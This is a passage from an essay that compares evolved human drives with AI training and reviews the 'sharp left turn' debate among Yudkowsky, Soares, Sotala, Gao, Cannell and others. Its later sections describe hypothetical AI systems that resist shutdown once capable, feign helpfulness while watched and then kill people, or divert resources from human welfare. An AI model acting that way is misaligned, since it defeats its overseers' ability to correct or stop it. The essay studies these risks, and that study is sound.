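Participants' explanations suggest the same. One philosopher in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr refused the machine because "I cannot ignore my husband and son". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such answers as mistakes, because Nozick's question was only about what would be good for the person choosing. They are still useful evidence about drives, since people would answer this way if they cared about their families and not merely about the feeling of having a family. However, all these choices are hypothetical, and about a third of those who refused in Weijers's test of Nozick's scenario ignored part of it, for example by doubting that the machine would work as promised.

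People react similarly to some real substitutes. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert and colleagues (2026) found that an AI program created more closeness than human partners did, but only when participants thought it was human. *Do people want empathy from AI?* reports that people also like sympathetic messages less once they learn that a program wrote them.

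Beliefs about the source may protect some drives from being satisfied by artificial substitutes. A cola tastes just as sweet to someone who has read the label, but a friendly message can lose its appeal if the reader learns that no friend wrote it. This protection is incomplete, since people become attached to chatbots they know aren't human and enjoy pornography without mistaking it for a partner.

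The absence of a substitute also explains less than it seems to. Most overeating involves real food rather than a substitute, and replacing sugar with a sweetener can even reduce the harm, as it did for the Dutch children. Couples in Seoul can stop at one child without a substitute for a second.

### Support from culture and institutions

The drives that carried over may be the ones that culture supports. Fairness towards strangers depends heavily on learned norms and on courts. Laws also require parents to feed their children and send them to school. dynomight suggests that birth rates would be even lower if parents didn't raise their children to want families.

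Favouritism towards relatives is a clear counterexample to the idea that drives carry over when institutions support them. Governments and the Catholic Church have tried to restrict it for centuries, and parents still find jobs for their children. Modern culture does encourage appetite, through advertising and cheap restaurants, but this makes the drive less successful at keeping people healthy. Almost any drive has some institutions that support it and others that oppose it, so a researcher who already knows whether a drive carried over can always find institutions that fit the explanation.

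A better test is what happens when one institution changes. Britain's levy on sugary drinks and New York's penalty for diplomats' unpaid parking fines both worked without requiring people to want anything different. Institutions can improve the results of a drive without strengthening it, so they help explain why some drives still lead to good results but are a poor explanation of why some remain strong.

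### Competition from other drives

The wish for children may have carried over poorly because other drives overrode it, as in Kim, Tertilt and Yum's model of Korean parents competing over schooling. Other drives can also override the desire for fairness, as when Indian villagers accepted very low shares of a large sum.

Appetite has the opposite problem, because other drives often fail to override it. Many people want to lose weight for their health or looks, but they are still hungry. A rule about competition between drives can explain both failures only if it also specifies how strong each drive needs to be. Pursuing one drive doesn't always hinder another, either. Swedish men who won large sums in lotteries had more children, perhaps because the money made them more attractive as partners or made a family easier to afford.

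Researchers can explain any drive's decline after the fact by saying that other drives outcompeted it. Experiments with prices can avoid this problem. If researchers predicted how many more children people would have when housing or schooling became cheaper, and births didn't rise, that would be evidence against the explanation.

### Surroundings that people build for themselves

Laland and Brown (2006), in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, argue that the human environment has changed less than all these explanations assume, because people build surroundings that suit them. Other animals do this too. The ancestors of earthworms moved onto land long ago, but earthworms still have bodies suited to life in water because their burrowing changes the soil so that they can draw water from it. On this view, a heated flat with a fridge meets much the same needs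 as a shelter with a fire and a store of food.

People also fix problems that their own building creates. Crowded towns spread measles, smallpox and typhoid, and people eventually responded with sewers, clean water and vaccines. If they can't find a technical solution, natural selection may change their genes instead. Some yam farmers in West Africa cleared patches of forest, which left standing water where mosquitoes could breed. A gene variant that protects against malaria then became more common among these farmers.

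Such changes could happen fairly quickly. Laland and Brown cite a typical strength of selection that would shift a trait by one standard deviation in about 500 years. At that rate, a trait could have shifted by half a standard deviation in the two and a half centuries since Britain began to industrialise. But selection would weaken the taste for sugar only if people who liked it more left fewer descendants, and there is no sign of that in the Framingham data.

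Laland and Brown's main evidence is population growth, which Tooby had also pointed to. Laland says in Scientific American's *Fast-Evolving Brains Helped Humans out of the Stone Age* that if people were suited only to ancestral conditions, their numbers should have shrunk when they moved into cities.

This explanation works well for parental care, since parents want healthy children and societies have built clinics that help keep them healthy. It works less well for food. Laland and Brown accept that the taste for salt, fat and sugar is an exception, but it points to a wider problem. Food companies designed products that suit people's tastes better than their health. People build things that satisfy their drives, but satisfying a drive may no longer achieve what it evolved to promote. *Anthropocene-related disease* (2020) similarly argues that people increasingly change their surroundings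 for prosperity and a better quality of life, and not only to sustain their fitness.

Population growth is also weak evidence about particular drives, because vaccines and clean water save children whether or not their parents' sense of fairness still works. Laland and Brown thought that populations with small families were roughly stable, and they called the break between adaptive behaviour and reproductive success largely unproven. The Uppsala study has since provided evidence of such a break, and South Korea's birth rate is far too low to keep its population stable.

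### Few cases and flexible targets

With only seven drives to compare, a worthless predictor could easily look good. If coin tosses decided whether each of the five predictors forecast success or failure for each drive, there would be about a 28% chance that at least one predictor got six or more of the seven drives right. Real predictors can match the results even more easily, because the people who propose them already know which drives did well.

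dynomight's attempt to score evolved goals illustrates how much depends on judgement. He took seven goals from a list that the psychologist Douglas Kenrick and colleagues published in 2010, and rated how strongly modern people pursue each one. A score of 0 meant that they ignore it, and 10 that they pursue it as strongly as their ancestors did. He gave status 10, immediate physical needs 9.5 and self-protection 9. Finding a mate and keeping one got 8 each, parenting 7 and affiliation, which covers friends and family, 6.

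The average was 8.2, but dynomight says he made the numbers up. Most of the scores have no baseline, since nobody knows, for example, how strongly ancestral people pursued friendship. The scores also measure how strong each drive is rather than how well it achieves its target. His 7 for parenting combines how much people care for their children with how many they have. Rated separately, care might get a 9 and the wish for children a 5, which would still average 7 but lead to a very different conclusion.

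dynomight also warns against painting the target around the arrow. People watch a great many short videos on their phones, but it would be silly to conclude that selection had succeeded in making them want to watch short videos. His remedy is also to define targets by their ancestral role, which rules out the videos but still leaves a good deal of choice.

Whether a drive counts as successful depends on how its target is defined. Appetite succeeds in every rich country if its target is avoiding starvation, but it often fails if its target is a well-nourished body, and both mattered to our ancestors. Similarly, an adopted child who thrives is a success for parental care if the target is any thriving child, but a misfire if the target is a thriving genetic child. The main ranking of parental care above appetite would hold however adoption is counted, since most parents raise their genetic children,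 but it depends on counting obesity as a failure of appetite.

Researchers could reduce this freedom by having one group write down the targets of drives not yet in the comparison, and another group, who haven't seen those targets, record what the drives do today. Disgust would be a good first case because people can smell rotten meat but can't perceive the germs that make them ill. If drives work best when people can perceive their targets, disgust should protect people much less well against clear, contaminated water than against food that smells bad.

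## Whether the surviving drives refute the claim that evolved values drift

People who study the risks of advanced AI also disagree about how to judge whether evolved drives succeeded, and many of them treat human evolution as a precedent. Selection shaped human motivations under one set of conditions, and people then became capable enough to transform those conditions. The drift claim is that their motivations diverged from what selection had favoured, and that the same could happen to AI systems that become far more capable than they were in training. Critics reply that the precedent is encouraging because people still love their children.

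The comparison rests on how developers build modern AI systems. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable settings. They score what it produces and repeatedly change the settings to improve the score, rather than writing goals into the system. Proponents of the drift claim compare the score to inclusive fitness and the trained system to a person. They call a system aligned if it pursues what its developers intended.

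### The drift claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote about the human half of this comparison long before modern AI. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), he imagined agents who cared only about inclusive fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce, and stop eating sweets if sweets began to harm their survival or reproduction. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became too ill to be a net help, and would then kill herself.

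Natural selection, the only process known to have produced general intelligence, favored inclusive fitness, but the people it produced don't pursue inclusive fitness. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky uses this fact to argue that training an AI system very hard on an exact measure does not make the system adopt that measure as its goal.

Yudkowsky also claims that human behaviour diverged from fitness long after farming began, when new technology, including contraception, arrived faster than selection could respond, and when people were reflecting more on themselves and taking more of their values from culture. He expects a rapid gain in AI capabilities to break many safeguards at about the same time. The fertility record supports the late timing better than the emphasis on technology, since French families began to shrink long before modern contraceptives existed.

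Yudkowsky argues that abilities would carry over to new conditions when goals don't, because experience corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken goals. An engineer who overestimates the strength of a bridge may see it fall down. An ancestral man who wanted sex but didn't care about having descendants got no such correction, because he was likely to have children anyway. Yudkowsky sums this up as "Capabilities generalize further than alignment", where "generalize" means to carry over to situations unlike those in training.

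Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, developed the same idea in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He argues that a system learns the same lessons about accurate thinking and good planning from many different tasks, so training on enough of them pushes it towards general competence. People, for example, landed on the Moon without generations of selection among rocket engineers. No comparable pressure pushes a system towards any particular goal. When people became able to reason about fitness, they invented condoms and went on enjoying good food, rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of fitness.

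Soares imagines a company that trains an AI system in video games and simulations. The system follows instructions, lets its operators remove it from a game, and answers moral questions correctly, so the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the system becomes capable enough to work out that it can't achieve its goals if someone switches it off. Soares expects its skills to carry over at that point, but not its willingness to be switched off. He calls this change a "sharp left turn".

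He adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but don't want to replace their enjoyment of meals with calculations about reproductive fitness. Appetite-suppressing drugs are only a partial exception, because people take them for their health or looks, not to leave more descendants.

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a wider audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases it as the claim that knowing selection or training produced a mind reveals little about what that mind will want under other conditions. It would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream, the sweetener sucralose or sex with contraception. Someone who knew only that ancestral people were often short of calories might have predicted that their descendants would seek out rich food, but not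 that they would pay for sweeteners without calories.

The book's other example, the peacock's tail, shows how hard it is to foresee what selection will produce. It isn't evidence that motivations go astray when the environment changes, because the tail evolved in the peacock's natural environment, through peahens' preference for males that had one.

### Selection for particular traits

Kaj Sotala thinks the drift claim misdescribes what selection did. He gives the example of a breeder who owns 100 moths and prefers pale ones. One gene affects their colour and has a pale and a dark version. Of the moths, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder lets all the moths with two pale copies breed, along with three quarters of the mixed ones and half of those with two dark copies.

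If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the original 120 pale copies give rise to 5,400 in the next generation, or 45 each. The 80 dark copies give rise to 2,600, or 32.5 each. The pale version therefore has higher fitness. But the breeder was selecting for pale moths, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly she favoured them, so it would be odd to say that she was selecting for fitness.

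In the wild, birds eat the moths they can see most easily, so the colour that selection favours can change with the surroundings. Dark moths became common in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones returned once the air was cleaner. Sotala concludes that selection has no single goal that people could have abandoned. It favoured a changing collection of traits, including care for offspring and, in some circumstances, sexual jealousy. People still have these traits and act on them. Even computer games appeal to old desires for stories, company and a feeling of competence. Some people choose not to have children because they also evolved to want other things.

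On this view, the precedent looks encouraging for AI. Training a system to care about human values would resemble selecting people who care about their children, and that care survived an enormous growth in human capabilities. Sotala suggests that an AI system might do even better, because developers could train it for one thing instead of a mixture of competing wants. But he is wary of analogies with evolution and thinks there are more direct reasons to worry about AI.

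The AI researcher Leo Gao accepted most of Sotala's biology but not his account of the moths. If a breeder chooses a colour on a whim, fitness depends on her choice, but in the wild a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce. Selection therefore consistently favours survival and reproduction, even though the colour that serves them changes. Gao seems right about this. Parental care also spread only because it kept children alive, and would have disappeared if it had stopped doing so.

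### Unchanged drives with changed results

Gao's main reply is that evolved values can drift even if the old drives survive. In his view, selection favoured certain drives because they reliably led to survival and reproduction. People still have those drives, but in a changed environment the drives can lead to something very different.

He gives an extreme example of how this could happen in AI. Suppose training has left a system with the goal of making tiny metal squiggles. While people can switch it off, it makes them happy, because otherwise they would switch it off and it would never make any squiggles. Once they can't, it kills them and makes squiggles. Its goal has stayed the same throughout, but its developers mistook a means for the goal.

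In response, Sotala accepted a weak version of the drift claim, which holds that a drive keeps operating whatever its results, so the reason it evolved doesn't guarantee what it will do in new conditions. The strong version holds that we should expect behaviour to depart so far from the original goal that it becomes practically unrecognisable. Sotala rejects this because people still recognisably want what their ancestors wanted. Gao answered that he needs only the weak version.

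Part of their disagreement concerns how far behaviour can change while a drive stays the same. Some drives, such as the urge to breathe, specify almost exactly what to do. Gao points out that others, such as curiosity or the fear of death, leave people to work out how to act on them, so behaviour can change abruptly when new means appear. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Once people had learned to manufacture vaccines and had set up international organisations, they eradicated smallpox. An outside observer might have thought humans had suddenly acquired a new drive.

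Sotala replies that ancient people would have understood this perfectly well. They hated disease, and if told about doctors who had abolished one, they might have celebrated the doctors as heroes. He thinks people would generally be pleased with the result if an AI system applied its values to new situations in the same way.

This reply assumes that training has already given the system the right values. Ancient people would approve of vaccines because they shared the drives that led modern people to develop vaccines. Likewise, developers could expect to approve of an advanced system's actions only if the system shared their values, and Gao's squiggle-maker doesn't.

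The two sides also measure different things. Sotala mostly means drive strength, while Gao asks about results, which include both target success and fitness effect. The evidence on human drives clearly supports the weak version, since people still want rich food and it now makes many of them ill. It supports the strong version less well, because parental care and status seeking still largely reach their targets. South Korea's birth rate is the best evidence for the strong version, but most Koreans still say they want children.

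### Loving children without maximizing fitness

Soares had already answered critics who cited people's love for their children. He says that love is compatible with his claim, which is only that people don't pursue fitness itself. To illustrate, he asks readers whether they would agree to die and have their atoms rearranged into something that spread their genes as efficiently as possible. Anyone who wanted to maximize fitness should be delighted by the offer, but most people would be appalled.

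He also asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children moved from biological bodies into silicon and no longer had genomes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* replies to this kind of test by arguing that selection favours new individuals who inherit one's traits, whatever material carries them, and that copying the molecules without producing such individuals would count as failure. On this view, silicon children who took after their parents might count as a success, and most people are at least somewhat aligned with the propagation of their genes.

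One mother argued that some people do try to maximize fitness, and said her first pregnancy had made her feel part of an organism that spans generations. A reader replied that a fitness maximizer would already have felt this way about her cousins before the pregnancy, only about an eighth as strongly. Her change in feeling is much easier to explain as the start of a parent's bond with a particular child. The mother later withdrew her argument.

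Soares makes the more controversial claim that the future would go badly if AI systems valued human good only in the way that people value fitness. People value many things that used to correlate with fitness, such as children, sex and good food. He argues that a small difference in values can have large effects once someone is powerful enough to pursue one set of values to the extreme.

Suppose a system scores 1 point for each unit of resources it spends on human welfare and 1.1 points for each unit it spends on something else. It looks harmless as long as people make it divide its resources equally. If it can later divide 100 units freely, it scores 100 points by spending them all on human welfare and 110 by spending them all on the other thing, so it spends nothing on people.

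That outcome depends on every unit being worth as much as the last. If each extra unit matters less, as in the model Cappelen and colleagues use for sharing money, the system could split its resources in proportion to the two weights. People would then get 1/2.1 of the total, or almost half. The damage from a small difference therefore depends on the form of the system's values as well as the size of the difference.

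Some of Soares's critics hope that AI systems will at least acquire kindness and fairness, because they will have to deal with others who need to trust them, much as early humans did. Soares calls this wishful thinking. The evidence on human fairness gives their hope only limited support, because people's fairness towards strangers depends a good deal on local norms and on feeling observed, and a very capable system might have less reason to care about either.

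### The argument from human numbers

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell judges the outcome by how many copies of human genes exist and considers what individual people want irrelevant. There are more than eight billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, and Cannell estimates that humans have done over 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. If growing intelligence usually led to disaster, he would expect archaeologists to have found the ruins of species that became too intelligent to reproduce.

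Cannell admits that no one would be around to notice if humans had died out in this way, which weakens the inference from human survival. He also argues that evolution provided several safeguards, so reproduction would continue if some failed. Many people want children for their own sake, and noble families cared a great deal about their bloodlines. If the other motives failed too often, genes that made people consciously want descendants would spread.

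The main objection, which TekhneMakre pressed in the comments, is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to the alternatives in the same population, not large numbers. TekhneMakre gives the example of two imaginary genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others of their species, but every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects.

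Suppose that couples start with an average of two surviving children. Carriers of gene A always have 10% more than non-carriers, but the gene's spread makes all families smaller, by 20% once everyone carries it. The gene still spreads because its carriers keep their 10% advantage. By the end, couples have an average of 2 × 1.1 × 0.8 = 1.76 surviving children, and the population is shrinking.

Carriers of gene B always have 10% fewer children than non-carriers, but if everyone carried it, all families would be 25% larger. Couples would then have 2 × 0.9 × 1.25 = 2.25 children. Selection still eliminates gene B, because its carriers always have fewer children than the non-carriers around them.

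Sotala describes how something similar can happen in nature when some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The taller plants take over, but once they all have trunks they shade one another and have less energy left for fruit. The average plant then leaves fewer offspring than the bushes did.

Cannell replied that selection also acts on groups and species, so a gene that damages its population can lose in the end. He considers the exact definition of evolutionary success a minor detail, because humans are not a failure on any reasonable definition. The critic answered that selection between genes in the same population is far more powerful than selection between species. Someone who picks a remarkable result and then declares that it was the goal all along could never find a case of misalignment.

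The critic has the stronger argument if the question is whether people adopted genetic fitness as their goal. Cannell is asking whether the whole process ended in catastrophe, and so far it hasn't. But a population can keep growing for decades after families become small, because so many people of childbearing age are already alive. One reader defended Cannell by pointing out that the world's fertility rate was still 2.3 children per woman, but more recent estimates put it very close to replacement level.

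### Poor sub-goals or successful ones

dynomight accepts that selection favours only reproductive success. He calls the simpler goals that people inherited, such as status and parenting, sub-goals, and thinks his mostly high scores for them could support two opposite conclusions.

One objection is that these were the wrong sub-goals. If people wanted as many descendants as possible, they would donate sperm or eggs to as many strangers as they could. A Dutch sperm donor may have as many as 1,000 biological children, far more than anyone could raise, but hardly anyone wants to copy him because donation satisfies none of the usual sub-goals. Gwern Branwen makes the same point about sperm banks, noting that men who know how to have hundreds of children still don't bother. Sotala replies that there were no sperm banks in the ancestral environment, so selection could not have favoured an urge to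 use them. That explains why the urge is missing, but it is also an example of the weak version of the claim, which he accepts.

One could dismiss donation as a special case. Birth rates are falling mainly because people don't care enough about having children, so the fault may lie in how strongly people pursue one of the sub-goals rather than in which sub-goals they have. The evidence suggests that both faults occur. The appetite for sweetness became a poor guide to nutrition once sweeteners existed. People's wish for children is aimed at roughly the right thing, but it is often weaker than their other wants.

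The other conclusion is that people acquired their sub-goals remarkably well. dynomight points out that births did not stop altogether when people invented birth control. People freeze their eggs, go through difficult fertility treatment and sometimes select embryos. But he also notes that men who don't donate sperm miss an enormous opportunity to increase their evolutionary fitness. An AI system might also lack anything like the upbringing that encourages people to want families.

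He partly accepts both conclusions. People care about their sub-goals, and learning where these came from barely changes how much they care. But intelligence also helps people find ways to satisfy a sub-goal without producing the result that once came with it. He adds that we should judge any success against how much the environment has changed, and that an AI system's environment might change more than ours did. Culture could also work against developers, because if AI systems exchanged ideas, the ideas that spread best might be those that encouraged systems to copy themselves.

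### Fitness, drives and AI training

These writers disagree more about what to compare human behaviour with than about the behaviour itself. The table lists the three standards they use and the assumptions about AI that each depends on.

| Standard | How people have done | Assumption about AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness, as the relative frequency of genes | Badly; most people pass up easy ways to have more descendants | Developers score results, and the system acquires whatever motives happened to score well |
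| Particular drives | Well on drive strength; on target success, well for parental care and badly for appetite | Developers can reinforce the motive they want and stick to it |
| Human numbers | Very well so far | The outcome can be good whatever individual systems want |

The result of an experiment with a simulated mouse can support opposite verdicts. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the mouse to find cheese in a maze, always putting the cheese in the upper right corner. When they later moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. The training failed if judged by the researchers' goal, which was for the mouse to find the cheese. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the mouse was highly consistent, because it kept doing exactly what training had reinforced.

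Pope therefore thinks that people should predict a system's behaviour from the actions that training reinforced rather than from an abstract description of the training goal. He cites *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which found that systems trained on existing records of behaviour often performed well even when the researchers replaced the rewards with zeros or reversed them. Developers can make such predictions only if they know which behaviour they have reinforced, and while the cheese stayed in the corner, going to the cheese looked the same as going to the corner.

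The comparison with drives also assumes that developers reward the same thing throughout. Sotala considers this consistency an important difference from evolution, which can favour a trait and later favour its opposite. Some bacteria produce a poison that kills their rivals, along with an antidote that protects them. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the poison only wastes energy, so selection favours bacteria that don't make it. When none of the bacteria make the poison, the antidote becomes useless and disappears, and the poison becomes an advantage again.

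Gao replied that AI training can also change what it rewards. A Go-playing program such as AlphaGo may learn a tactic that beats weak opponents but loses once its opponents improve. Sotala answered that the program is still rewarded for winning, so training pushes it in a consistent direction. Gao suspects that AlphaGo learned a collection of habits for different situations rather than a single drive to win. Training pushes today's language models in a less consistent direction than it pushed AlphaGo, because developers train them to predict text, please human raters and complete tasks.

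Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) presents the case for Soares's claim and the opposite case, that alignment carries over further than capabilities do. Byrnes traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how far people will supervise AI systems. People who check what a system does as it meets new situations can correct a goal that has gone wrong, but a system that learns and acts on its own may find options its training never covered. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic but suggests some approaches that might work.

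Nobody supervised human evolution, so no one could respond when people began to have sex without having children. Soares accepts that AI developers can foresee such problems and change the training, but he thinks current proposals don't use this advantage well enough.

Critics of the 2025 book have questioned whether it should rely on such comparisons at all. As the title of Hanson's essay suggests, one difficulty is that an argument against any mind that forms under new conditions seems to apply to our human descendants as well as to AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that a book with such a confident title should be full of evidence but instead depends heavily on parables and analogies.
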